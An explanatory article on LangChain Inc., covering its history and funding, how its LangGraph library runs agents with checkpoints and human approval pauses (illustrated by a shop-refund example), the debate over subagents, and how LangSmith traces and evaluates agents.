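# LangChain: the company, its agent software and its security record

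## How a side project became an agent company

LangChain is an open-source library, a collection of ready-made code, for building applications on large language models. Harrison Chase released it in October 2022 while working at Robust Intelligence, a machine-learning startup. In early 2023 he and a former colleague, Ankush Gola, started a company around it, LangChain Inc., based in San Francisco. The library is still free, and the company earns its money from LangSmith, a paid platform on which businesses record, test and run software agents. Investors valued the company at $3 billion in November 2026.

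### Models, tools and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that continues or answers a prompt. By itself it only produces text, so it cannot run a database query it has written or consult a document that was in neither its training data nor the prompt. Developers get around this with tool calls. The program around the model lists the functions it can run, such as a search or a database query. When the model's output includes a structured request for one of them, with the inputs filled in, the program runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. LangChain was an early agent framework, a code library that supplies this loop, along with memory and tool connections, so that developers do not have to write their own.

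People disagree more about what an agent is. Chase wrote that he heard the question almost daily. In *What is an agent?*, a company blog post that the index Plushcap dates to June 2024, he defined an agent in technical terms as software that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, which a programmer ordinarily fixes beforehand. In an agent, the model's output determines what runs next.

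Chase admitted that this definition is broader than most people would want. It covers a program in which a model only sends each incoming question down one of two paths, which few people would call an agent. He therefore adopted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. On Chase's scale, that program, a "router", sits near the bottom. A system that also decides whether to repeat its steps or stop is higher up. At the top are systems that build their own tools and reuse them later, such as Voyager, a research program that learned skills in the game Minecraft.

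Ou's *What is an AI agent?* (2026), written for the company, restated the definition almost unchanged and broke it into three questions: who decides what each step produces, which step comes next, and which steps are available. A model in a fixed sequence of prompts decides only the first. A router also decides the second, and only the most autonomous systems decide the third.

The definition suits the company's business. Chase's post goes on to argue that the more "agentic" a system is, the more it needs an orchestration framework and new kinds of testing and monitoring, all of which LangChain Inc. supplies. The company's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about that argument. There is less reason to doubt the definition, which is close to one that Ou quotes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ou also warns that a fixed workflow or a single model call will outperform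 an agent on simpler tasks.

### The loop inside an agent

The best-known method for letting a model decide control flow came from outside the company. *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) appeared in October 2022, the month Chase released his library. Earlier methods had models either reason in words or choose actions, and *ReAct* interleaved the two. It took the set A of actions open to an agent, such as running a search, and enlarged it to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An output from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and returns no result, but it stays in the prompt and so influences what the model produces next. To show a model the pattern, Yao and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, for which human annotators had simply typed out their thoughts alongside their actions.

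Suppose a user asks how many people live in the city where Marie Curie was born, and the agent's only tool is a search function. The model first writes a thought, that the next step is to find the city's name so that its population can be looked up. It then writes an action, a search for Marie Curie. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result, called the "observation", to the prompt. The observation includes the word Warsaw. The program calls the model again with everything so far, and the model writes a second thought, that the next step is to find Warsaw's population, and a second search. The new observation gives the population as about 1.86 million. On the third call, the model writes an answer instead of another action, and the loop ends.

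The program is an agent in Chase's sense because the model, not a programmer, determined during the run that the birthplace had to come first. But every round requires an extra model call with a longer prompt than the last, and a wrong observation early on can cause errors in every later step.

Researchers disagree about why the method works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the solved examples in the prompt and found that the gains came from how closely those examples resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Even swapping in synonyms disturbed performance. This is a serious objection to the original account of why the prompts helped, at least on sequential tasks such as those in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. It is a weaker objection to the loop as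 a way of organising a program, because developers have since trained models to make tool calls without solved examples in the prompt. In October 2025, Chase (2025) described the tool-calling loop as synonymous with the word "agent" in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*.

### From a question-answering bot to a popular library

Much of what people built with LangChain was simpler than an agent. Many wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about a firm's own documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. A typical program cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the lists in a vector store, a database that can find the entries closest to a given one. The program converts each question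 in the same way, fetches the nearest passages and puts them into the prompt beside the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method more than two years before LangChain existed. That version involved further training of the model and achieved the best results of its time on three question-answering tasks. The form that spread after ChatGPT was usually cruder and needed no training.

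Before creating LangChain, Chase worked at Robust Intelligence on a similar program, a bot that grew into Notion QA, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. Notion QA is an open-source tool that answers plain-language questions about a company's pages in the document app Notion. Around September 2022, Chase was planning to leave Robust Intelligence, and at meetups he kept running into people who were experimenting with language models and solving the same problems in similar ways. He put those common patterns into a single Python package, which he recalls had about 800 lines. He writes that he had no idea how big the technology would become.

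ChatGPT launched a month later, and many programmers wanted to build something with an LLM. In *LangChain's Second Birthday* (2024), Chase gave two reasons why they picked his library. It connected to all the most popular model providers, about three at the time, and it had ready-made sequences of steps, called "chains", that ran with five lines of code. He soon added more connections and more templates for RAG, querying databases and extracting structured facts from text.

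The connections mattered because each provider and each vector store had its own format for requests. Four models and five stores make twenty pairings, but a library that gives all models one interface and all stores another needs only nine connectors. It also lets a developer change models without rewriting most of the program, which was very useful in 2023, when a better model might appear within weeks. The advantage grew with the market, since outside volunteers wrote many of the connectors. By October 2024 Chase counted over 70 model providers, more than 700 integrations of all kinds and 4,000 contributors, twice as many contributors as a year before.

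Chase dates the company to February 2023, so statements that LangChain was "founded in 2022" refer to the project. For its first months, before there was a company, Chase kept the project in his personal account on the code-hosting site GitHub.

### The agent boom of 2023

In the spring of 2023, two open-source programs from outside LangChain made agents briefly famous. AutoGPT took a broad goal from the user and called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, letting the model set its own subtasks and act on them. BabyAGI kept a to-do list that the model extended and reordered as it went. Both sat near the top of Chase's scale, and neither was reliable enough for much real work. Sequoia Capital, one of LangChain's investors, recalls on its podcast page *LangChain's Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents* that the two programs caught people's imagination "and then things went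 quiet". In a companion piece, *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, it judged with hindsight that AutoGPT had been too general and unconstrained.

LangChain grew quickly in the same months. According to Contrary Research, it had 5,000 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, in February 2023 and 18,000 in April. ChatGPT was popular and people were excited about agents during that period, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed to the growth.

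People outside LangChain developed RAG and the ReAct loop and wrote the programs that set off the agent boom. Chase describes the early library as a set of patterns he had seen others use, together with a lot of experiments with prompting. He and his contributors turned methods from papers into functions that a programmer could try in an afternoon, with interchangeable models and document stores. A competent developer could have written the ReAct loop by hand in a fairly short program, and some did. It seems fair to credit LangChain with getting many more people to try agents, and sooner, but not with making agents possible.

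Developers also used LangChain to build *ChemCrow* (2023), a chemistry assistant that connected an LLM to 18 tools, including web and literature search. ChemCrow took its workflow from ReAct and a related paper, MRKL.

The library was quick to pick up because it came with ready-made pieces. But by the summer of 2023, Chase recalls, developers were complaining that these pieces got in their way once they tried to customise them for real products. The company responded with a second free library, LangGraph, for closer control over an agent's steps, and later with a third, Deep Agents, for long tasks.

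### Free libraries and a paid platform

Investors had put $460 million into LangChain Inc. by November 2026. The dates and lead investors below come from MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). The Series A valuation comes from Business Insider, which reported it in April 2023, months before the company disclosed the round.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
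|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2023 | $10m | Benchmark | not given |
| Series A | disclosed February 2024 | $25m | Sequoia Capital | at least $200m |
| Series B | October 2025 | $125m | IVP | $1.25bn |
| Series C | November 2026 | $300m | CapitalG | $3bn |

CapitalG is an independently operated growth fund owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. LangChain announced the Series C on 13 November. *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that LangChain had 435 full-time staff and planned to have 850 by the end of 2027. It also had 60 engineers and architects who work directly with customers, which suggests that large buyers need a good deal of help.

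The business model is common among open-source companies. Anyone may use the libraries for free, including in commercial products. Deutscher (2026) explains in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* that the revenue comes from LangSmith. A developer who knows the free library may bring it into an employer's project, and the employer may later pay for LangSmith to find out why its agent keeps failing. According to its about page, *Enabling every company to own their intelligence*, the company also uses the open-source projects to work out good patterns for agents before building them into the platform. LangSmith works with agents that use none of these libraries too, so the company can sell to developers who dislike its framework.

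Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) lists LangChain's prices. A free tier allows one user and 5,000 traces (records of single agent runs) a month. The next tier costs $39 per user per month and includes 10,000 traces, with further charges for heavier use. The company negotiates prices privately with large customers.

LangChain Inc. has not disclosed its revenue, how many organisations pay, or how many renew. It says more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, but that number may include many on the free tier. The closest figure to a count of paying customers is an older one from March 2026, when the company reported over 300 enterprise customers, according to AI Engineer's *AI agent frameworks and development infrastructure*. Some of the remaining thousands presumably pay for the $39 tier, but outsiders cannot tell how many, so they cannot compare the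 $3 billion valuation with sales.

The argument for that price is that LangChain is neutral. A business that uses models from several providers may prefer to supervise its agents with a single tool that none of those providers owns. But Nexithon Technologies points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all offer their own agent tools, often within an account the customer already pays for, and a business that settles on one of these suppliers may see LangSmith as a duplicate. Mo Jomaa, a partner at CapitalG, called the field "an insanely competitive market" while investing in it. The Series B announcement, *LangChain raises $125M to build the platform for agent engineering* (2025), lists Workday and Cisco as users of LangChain's products and their venture arms as new investors, so both firms have a financial interest in the company they endorse.

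The company publishes download counts more readily than sales figures. Contrary Research gives 28 million downloads a month for December 2024. In October 2025 Chase reported 80 million a month for LangChain alone, and the Series B announcement that day gave 90 million for LangChain and LangGraph together. The newest figure, from November 2026, is more than 350 million a month. Nexithon Technologies notes that this total also includes Deep Agents and other projects, so it does not show that use of LangChain itself nearly quadrupled in a year.

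These figures count downloads rather than people. Many software teams have servers that rebuild and test a program after every change, and each rebuild may download the library again. Downloads can also understate use, since a large firm can download a package once and pass copies to hundreds of employees, but the overcounting is probably much larger. Chase's October 2025 post mentions "over a million developers" alongside the 80 million monthly downloads. That could mean as many as 80 downloads per developer per month, and hardly anyone installs a library by hand that often. Combined totals also count some installations twice, because LangChain has run on top of LangGraph since version 1.0, released in October 2025, and installing LangChain also downloads LangGraph.

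In October 2025, LangChain said that 35 percent of Fortune 500 companies used its services. Its about page, which also reports more than one billion total downloads, still gives the same figure. The company may not have updated the percentage.

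## How LangChain's software runs an agent

### Chains, and why developers complained about them

Besides its chains, early LangChain had a ready-made agent loop called AgentExecutor, which ran the ReAct cycle with whatever tools the developer gave it. The library supplied nearly everything in both the chains and AgentExecutor, including the prompts.

This became a problem when the supplied parts did not fit. In September 2023 Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, named Max Woolf among the library's critics. Woolf had spent a month at BuzzFeed trying to build a recipe chatbot with LangChain. To show what had gone wrong, he rebuilt a small version that was supposed to talk like a whimsical television chef. His instructions did not reach the model because the agent loop read them from a different setting, which he later found on an unrelated page of the documentation. When he used that setting,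 the program crashed because the model greeted the user in the chef's voice instead of using the strict data format that LangChain's own prompt required for every reply.

Woolf also objected that LangChain's prompt templates added little to Python's built-in text substitution, and that its many connectors tied developers to other LangChain code. He went back to a simpler loop, which immediately gave better conversations, and later published a small package of his own. The crash happened partly because models then needed a lot of prompting to produce a usable tool call. But a developer who could not see LangChain's prompt was unlikely to work out why the two sets of instructions clashed.

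LangChain (2023) conceded in August that its prompts had been "a bit hidden and hard to change". It introduced the LangChain Expression Language (LCEL), in which a developer joins a prompt, a model and any later steps with a vertical bar. The developer can see each part in the code and replace it.

LCEL did not end the complaints. Octomind, whose agents write and repair automated software tests, used LangChain in production for more than a year before dropping it. Fabian Both explained his company's decision in June 2024 in *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*. He compared two programs that translate a word into Italian. The one that used OpenAI's own package needed one class and one function call, while the LangChain one needed three classes and four calls. He also listed LCEL's vertical bar among the complications, although LCEL was meant to remedy the 2023 complaint.

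Translating one word doesn't require a framework, and Both admitted that the example was trivial. His account of Octomind's real agents is better evidence. The team wanted to build an agent that could start other agents and work with them, and to change an agent's tools during a run. LangChain offered no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so the team scaled back its plans.

In the Hacker News discussion of the post, Chase replied that the first version "absolutely abstracted away too much". He said LangGraph was meant to replace AgentExecutor. One user who had tried LangGraph for a month called it a fancy and limited version of the conditional statements that every programming language already has. Engineers at Microsoft (2024), some of whom had strongly advocated LangChain in early 2023, advised developers in September 2024 to try a simple program with a fixed path before building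 an agent.

The largest change came in October 2025, when the company rewrote LangChain to run on top of LangGraph. Runkle (2025), in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, acknowledged that the old abstractions were "sometimes too heavy". Version 1.0 moved the old chains into a separate package and built the main one around a single function, create_agent, which runs the tool-calling loop. Developers customise it with "middleware", code that runs at set points in the loop. The ready-made middleware can shorten a conversation before it outgrows the prompt, remove email addresses and phone numbers, or hold a tool call until a person approves it.

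The critics seem to have been largely right about the 2023 library, and the company has said much the same. Version 1.0 gives developers more control, but they still have to learn the framework's own concepts, and Chase admits that LangGraph was harder to learn than LangChain. Frequent breaking changes were another complaint in 2023, and the company has promised none before version 2.0.

### State, nodes and edges

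A chain runs from beginning to end and cannot return to an earlier step. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024), which announced the library of the same name that January, gave the example of a RAG program whose first search finds nothing useful. The program should then search again with a better query, which requires a loop. AgentExecutor could loop, but it left nearly every decision to the model. With LangGraph, a programmer can define the permitted paths and use the model's output to choose among them.

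A LangGraph program has a state, nodes and edges. The state is a shared record of what the run has gathered so far, stored under named keys. Nodes are ordinary functions that read the state, do work such as calling a model or a tool, and return changes to the state. Edges determine which node runs next. An edge may always lead to the same node, or a routing function may pick the next node based on the state.

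According to LangChain's documentation, a new value replaces the old one unless the developer attaches a merging rule, or "reducer", to that key. Without one, each new message in a conversation would erase the earlier ones.

*Building LangGraph* (Campos, 2025) explains that LangGraph runs the graph in rounds. At the start of each round, the software checks which parts of the state have changed and which nodes depend on them. It runs those nodes at the same time, each with its own copy of the state. When all of them have finished, it applies their changes in an order that does not depend on which finished first, so two parallel searches produce the same combined state whichever is quicker.

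The run ends when no nodes are left to run or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Since version 1.1.4 the default limit has been 10,007, so a developer worried about an agent looping, with a paid model call each time, should set a much lower limit.

Between rounds, LangGraph can save a checkpoint, which holds the state and the name of the next node. Checkpoints are a major reason to divide an agent into steps. A programmer could write the same agent as one long loop, but a half-finished function is hard to save and continue on another machine. Campos points out that if an agent fails in the ninth minute of a ten-minute task, starting again is slow and expensive. With checkpoints, the agent can restart from the last completed step.

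According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, developers can have LangGraph save each checkpoint before the next step starts, save it while the next step runs, or save only when the run stops. The last option is the fastest, but a crash partway through the run then loses all the intermediate work.

### A refund that needs approval

Suppose a shop has an agent that may refund up to $50 by itself, and a customer asks for $80 back for a broken lamp. The agent's graph has three nodes. The "read" node calls a model to extract the order number and the amount from the customer's message. The "ask" node pauses for a manager, and the "pay" node calls the payment service.

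After the read node, a routing function checks the amount and sends anything up to $50 straight to the pay node and anything above that to the ask node. The limit is in ordinary code rather than a prompt, so a customer cannot argue the model out of it. But two separate requests for $40 would both go straight to the pay node unless the code also counts earlier refunds.

If the manager approves, LangGraph saves five checkpoints:

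| Checkpoint | Saved state | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | start |
| 2 | message: "My lamp arrived broken. Please refund $80." | read |
| 3 | the same, plus order: 1042, amount: 80 | ask |
| 4 | the same, plus approved: yes | pay |
| 5 | the same, plus refunded: 80 | none |

The pause comes between checkpoints 3 and 4. The ask node calls a function named interrupt with the question for the manager. LangGraph then stops the run and passes the question to the surrounding program, which might show the manager a message with two buttons. Nothing has to keep running in the meantime, so the manager can answer a minute later or two weeks later.

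Each run has a thread ID, which LangGraph uses to find the run's saved state. To resume, the program sends the manager's answer with the same ID. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs the ask node again, and this time the interrupt function returns "yes" instead of stopping the run. The node records the approval, and a second routing function sends the run to the pay node. If the manager had refused, that function would have ended the run without a payment.

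Developers who use LangChain's create_agent do not have to build this graph themselves. They can add approval middleware, which checks each tool call against a policy and pauses for review if the policy requires it. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it or "respond", according to LangChain's documentation.

The last option is meant for tools used to ask a person a question. LangChain warns developers not to use it to refuse an action, because the software treats the reply as a successful tool result. If a manager responded to a proposed refund with "no, that's too much", the tool wouldn't run and no money would be sent. But the model would receive the reply as the output of a successful refund, and might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

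### What can happen twice

LangGraph saves full checkpoints between rounds, not in the middle of a node. According to LangChain's documentation, when a run resumes after a pause, the node restarts from its first line rather than from the line where it stopped. This does no harm in the graph above, because the ask node only prepares a question before it pauses.

Suppose the developer puts all the payment code in one node. The node pays the $50 that the agent may refund without approval, then pauses for a manager to approve the other $30. When the manager approves, the node starts again from the top, pays another $50, reaches the interrupt, receives the approval and pays the $30. The customer gets $130 instead of the $80 requested. If the manager had refused, the customer would still have received $100, twice the agent's limit.

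Teams have run into milder versions of this in practice. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, Anthony reported duplicate log entries every time a run resumed. His team also had work that was meant to run only once, before a person checked it. He asked whether a node could detect that LangGraph was resuming it. Someone replied that there is no supported way to do this and that the repetition is intended. Anthony decided to split the nodes in two, though he had complained that this felt like ceremony.

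Splitting the nodes fixes the $130 refund, because the payment then comes after the approval. But if the computer crashes after the payment service has sent the $80 and before the pay node has finished, LangGraph has no record of the payment, and a retry sends the money again. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique key, so that the payment service can detect a repeated request and ignore it. This makes the payment "idempotent", meaning safe to repeat.

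LangChain also lets developers wrap an action in a "task". LangGraph saves the task's result and reuses it when a run resumes. This would prevent the second $50 payment after an ordinary pause, but not after a crash that came between making the payment and saving its result.

Like LangGraph, the software for long-running programs from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, repeats an interrupted step by default. For card charges, AWS recommends a setting that attempts the step at most once. That avoids double payments, but after a crash the customer may get nothing until somebody notices.

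Another risk of a long pause is that the facts may change before the manager answers. For example, the customer may already have got the money back through the bank. LangChain advises looking up outside facts such as prices, stock and policy again before acting on an old approval. The developer has to write that check, because the checkpoint contains only what was true when LangGraph saved it.

### Deep Agents and the dispute over subagents

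The refund agent needs only a few steps. An agent that researches a market or rewrites a large program may need hundreds, and its prompt fills up with old search results and abandoned attempts. Deep Agents is meant for this kind of work. According to Deutscher, its main additions are a planning tool, a virtual file system and the ability to create subagents.

The planning tool lets the model write and update a list of tasks, which keeps the overall aim in the prompt as the work goes on. The file system stores long documents and notes, so the model can call up a passage when it needs one instead of keeping everything in the prompt. A subagent is a second agent with its own prompt. The main agent gives it a task, such as finding out what a competitor charges, and gets back the result without the fifty pages the subagent may have read to find it.

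Chase calls this sort of work "context engineering", which means choosing what goes into the prompt at each step. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, he argues that it has been fundamental to long-running agents and that better models alone do not explain their progress.

Subagents are the most contested of these features. In his June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that subagents that cannot see each other's work will make conflicting ones. In his hypothetical example, two subagents split the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background in the style of Super Mario, the other builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the main agent has to combine the two. Yan recommended using a single agent that works through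 the task in order and keeps the full history, summarizing the older parts if the history gets too long.

Anthropic published nearly the opposite result a day later. Its research system used one Claude model to direct several others that searched in parallel, and it scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. Anthropic estimated that the system used about 15 times as many tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge, as an ordinary chat. A single agent used about four times as many, so the gain required spending nearly four times as much as a single agent would. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in results on a separate web-browsing test. Some of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

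Yan and Anthropic disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they had different work in mind. The parts of a program have to fit together, while the results of searches on separate questions usually don't. Anthropic said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. A few days later, Chase similarly wrote that several agents are easier to manage when they mostly read than when they mostly write. This seems a sensible rule for deciding when to use the subagents in Deep Agents. It also suggests having one agent write the final report or program, even when several have gathered the material.

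### Rival toolkits

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all now offer agent toolkits that include the tool-calling loop. A simple program may need neither these nor LangChain. A user asked on LangChain's forum why there were so many abstractions (Sanctious, in *Is langchain/langgraph bloated?*) and was told that a program making one model call with a fixed prompt needs neither LangChain nor LangGraph. Campos conceded the same about very short agents, and added that the biggest competitor to any framework is using no framework.

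Another, more ambitious argument against frameworks is that a good enough model needs little structure around it. Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* described a 2025 dispute on this point, in which Chase wrote a long rebuttal calling OpenAI's guide to building agents misguided. The newsletter traced the dispute to a split between people who would let a big model direct the work and people who would write the workflow in code. Models have improved a great deal since, which strengthens the case for relying on the model. But some rules have little to do with how capable the model is. A shop with a $50 refund limit, for example, will probably want ordinary code to enforce it however good the model becomes.

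Long runs are a stronger reason to use a framework, or at least some of LangGraph's features. In *Designing an Agent Runtime from First Principles*, Pan (2026) criticizes most frameworks for treating an agent as a function that a program calls and waits for. Pan argues that this works in a demonstration but fails when a task hits a provider's usage limit at step 23, after 45 minutes, with no saved state to resume from. LangGraph's checkpoints provide that saved state.

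Other companies, such as Temporal, also sell software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. Campos says that LangChain's engineers considered such tools before building LangGraph but decided against them, partly because the tools added a delay between steps and could not show a model's output as it appeared. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a pre-release plugin from 2026, now runs LangGraph agents on Temporal's platform, with automatic retries and time limits. A team that uses both still describes its agent in LangGraph but relies on Temporal to keep the agent running.

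Another reason to choose a separate framework is the freedom to change model providers, though this matters little to a business that has settled on one. Such a business may still find LangChain's connectors useful. In *Thoughts on replacing langchain with native orchestration*, on OpenAI's forum, one developer found OpenAI's toolkit simpler to design with but called LangChain "extremely helpful" for connecting an agent to document stores.

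A large supplier's toolkit is not necessarily the safer long-term choice. *Langchain 1.0* (2025), a developer's review of the release, notes that Microsoft had recently put its popular AutoGen framework into maintenance mode in favour of a newer one that fits more closely with its own AI services. Developers using AutoGen had to either move to the new framework or stay on one that Microsoft no longer planned to develop. LangChain's users faced a similar choice in October 2025, although the company kept the old code available in a separate package and promised to support it for an extended period.

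## How LangSmith records and tests agents

### Why agents are hard to debug

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a programmer can repeat a failure to find its cause. An agent may behave differently each time, because models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely ones, and a different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call and then to different results. Langfuse (2024), which competes with LangSmith, points out that two runs with the same question can also diverge because the program put different documents or saved memories into the prompt.

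People also tend to notice errors late. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent on 1 December whether a lamp bought on 20 October can still be returned. The shop allows 30 days for returns, but its document store contains an old policy that allowed 60. The agent finds the old policy and tells the customer yes. No step crashes and the answer reads well, so the shop may not notice the mistake until the lamp arrives.

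### A trace of one run

LangSmith's basic record is the trace, which covers every model call and tool call in a run. A trace of the lamp conversation might look like this:

| Step | Result | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | "Yes, you can return it until 19 December." | 5.1 s | 2,570 |
| ├ Model call | request for the order | 1.1 s | 650 |
| ├ Tool call: order lookup | lamp, bought 20 October | 0.3 s | – |
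| ├ Model call | request for the returns policy | 1.2 s | 725 |
| ├ Tool call: policy search | one document | 0.6 s | – |
| │ └ Document retrieval | old policy, 60 days | 0.5 s | – |
| └ Model call | the answer | 1.9 s | 1,195 |

The mistake is in the document retrieval. The last model call applied the 60-day policy correctly, so a better model or a reworded prompt would probably not have helped. The shop needs to delete the old document. The trace also shows that the three model calls took 4.2 of the 5.1 seconds, so a faster search would save the customer little time.

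According to LangChain's *Observability concepts*, LangSmith records these steps automatically for agents built with LangChain, LangGraph and several other companies' tools. Developers of other agents have to mark the functions they want it to record. LangSmith links the traces of one conversation into a "thread", since a wrong answer in the fifth message may be caused by something in the first.

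LangSmith's cloud service deletes traces after 180 days unless the developer copies them into a test dataset. A shop that expects refund disputes after that would need to keep its own copies. Traces can contain customers' addresses and internal company data. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that businesses can keep traces on their own servers or turn tracing off.

LangChain promised in its Series B announcement that developers could "see exactly how your agent thinks and acts". Traces are good evidence of how an agent acts but much weaker evidence of how it "thinks", because they contain the model's input and output text, not the computation in between. If the search had returned both policies and the model had applied the old one, the trace would not show why. The developer could ask the model for its reasons, but the reply would also be generated text and might have little to do with what produced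 the first answer. The developer would learn more by removing the old policy from the prompt and running the agent several more times.

### Datasets and evaluators

After fixing the agent, the shop should test it on more than the question that went wrong. In LangSmith, developers collect test cases in a dataset. Each case has an input and usually a reference output, the answer the developer wants, which the agent does not see. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts* suggests starting with 10 to 20 cases written by hand and adding real conversations later. LangSmith runs one version of the agent on every case, and evaluators score the results. The developer then tests the next version on the same cases and compares the scores.

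Some evaluators are ordinary code, which works well when a rule can decide whether the agent passed. LangChain's *Evaluation types* includes a function that checks whether an agent made all the expected tool calls. The lamp run would pass that check because the agent did search the policies, so the developer would also need to check which document the search returned. Strict rules about steps can also fail an agent that reached the right answer in a different way. It seems sensible to score the final answer first, then add checks on steps where the agent has gone wrong before.

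People can judge tone and unusual cases better than a simple rule can, but they are slow. The third option is an LLM judge, a model that receives the agent's output and grading instructions. A judge that saw only the lamp answer might well pass it, since the answer is clear and polite. If the judge also had the reference output, "No, the 30 days ended on 19 November", it could easily compare the two.

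LangSmith can also run evaluators on live conversations, but these conversations have no reference outputs to compare replies against. Live scoring is therefore better at catching rude or badly formatted replies than confident factual mistakes.

A dataset is also only useful if it resembles what real users do. *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), the consultancy 8th Light's notes from LangChain's conference, describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft tested an agent on simulated customers and then got poor results with real ones. The simulated customers were patient and gave plenty of detail, while real riders were impatient and answered in a word or two. Lyft then trained a model on what riders had written and used it to simulate more difficult customers. This made the tests harder and brought their results closer to those in production.

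### How far to trust an LLM judge

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. No judge was best on all five sets of tasks, and none had a precision above 70 percent, which means the experts disagreed with about three in ten or more of the runs each judge marked as successful. The fixed rules that came with the tasks tended instead to miss real successes.

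These judges used models that are well out of date, and newer ones probably do better. But a developer can't assume that a judge will be accurate on a new kind of task, and LangChain warns that judges' scores need careful review. For example, a developer can have people grade a sample of the same outputs, then check how often the judge agrees with them and look separately at the bad outputs it passed.

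Developers already seem cautious about LLM judges. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Among respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot, 52 percent used LLM judges, but 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people check the results.

Cost is another problem, since judging every live conversation means paying for at least one more model call per conversation. In *The Agent Lake*, a LangChain post from November 2026, Sam Crowder recommends "decision models", which return a probability or a choice from a fixed list instead of written text. They are cheaper, so a business can score more of its traffic, but their scores also need to be compared with human grades.

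### When four more passes may be luck

Suppose the shop has a dataset of 50 cases. The old version of its agent passes 40 (80 percent) and the new one passes 44 (88 percent). Many teams would release the new version based on that increase.

The total hides some movement in both directions. The new version fixed six of the old failures but failed two cases that the old one had passed. The other 42 cases came out the same both times, so they don't help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the eight changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of six or more heads in eight tosses is

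(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.145.

A two-sided sign test also counts splits of at least six to two in the old version's favour, which doubles the probability to about 0.29. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 29 percent of the time. The new version may be better, but this result is weak evidence of that. Even seven fixes and one new failure would give a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

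More cases would help. With 200 cases and the same proportions, or 24 fixes and 8 new failures, the p-value would fall to about 0.007. The shop should also run each version several times, because some cases may pass on one run and fail on another even if the agent hasn't changed. LangChain did this when it tested OpenWiki, a tool that compiles documents into a linked wiki for agents. In *How to build evidence-grounded agent memory with OpenWiki and Graphs*, Eugene Liu describes asking 80 simple questions and 50 that required connecting several documents, each three times. The wiki made the agent about five times as accurate on the multi-document questions, but on the simple ones an agent without it was just as accurate and faster.

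The shop should read the two new failures before deciding. LangSmith's comparison view marks them in red and the fixes in green. If the six fixes correct clumsy wording and the two failures are refunds to the wrong people, the old version is better whatever the p-value. And if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same 50 cases, the score will stop being a reliable guide to how it handles new ones. A separate set of cases that they don't look at while making changes would help.

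### From a debugging tool to a platform

LangChain released LangSmith as a closed beta in July 2023 for debugging and testing LLM applications, and opened it to everyone in February 2024. By October 2025, LangSmith also included a service for deploying agents, previously named LangGraph Platform, and a preview of a tool for building agents without code. In August 2026, LangChain added Managed Deep Agents, for which it runs the underlying servers for customers.

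The names change often. The deployment service was still "Deployment" on the company's website in late October 2026, and by 24 November the site listed "Agent Server" in its place. The main products on that date were:

| Product | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Observability | recording and inspecting traces |
| Evaluation | scoring agents on datasets and live traffic |
| Engine | finding improvements to agents automatically |
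| Agent Server | deploying and running agents |
| Sandboxes | running code that agents write, apart from other systems |
| LLM Gateway | controlling agents' calls to models |
| Fleet | building agents without code |

This makes LangSmith more convenient for a business that wants a single supplier, but harder to leave. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that customers on some plans can export their traces in bulk, but they would still have to work out how to move their tests and rebuild their access rules elsewhere. It also means a security flaw in LangSmith could expose more than old logs.

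### What the customer figures show

LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith. In February 2024, Huang wrote in *Partnering with LangChain*, for the investor Sequoia Capital, that more than 5,000 companies were already using it every month. If the two figures are comparable, the number of users grew by only about 40 percent in almost three years. They may not be, because "use" could mean a monthly login in one and a paid contract in the other.

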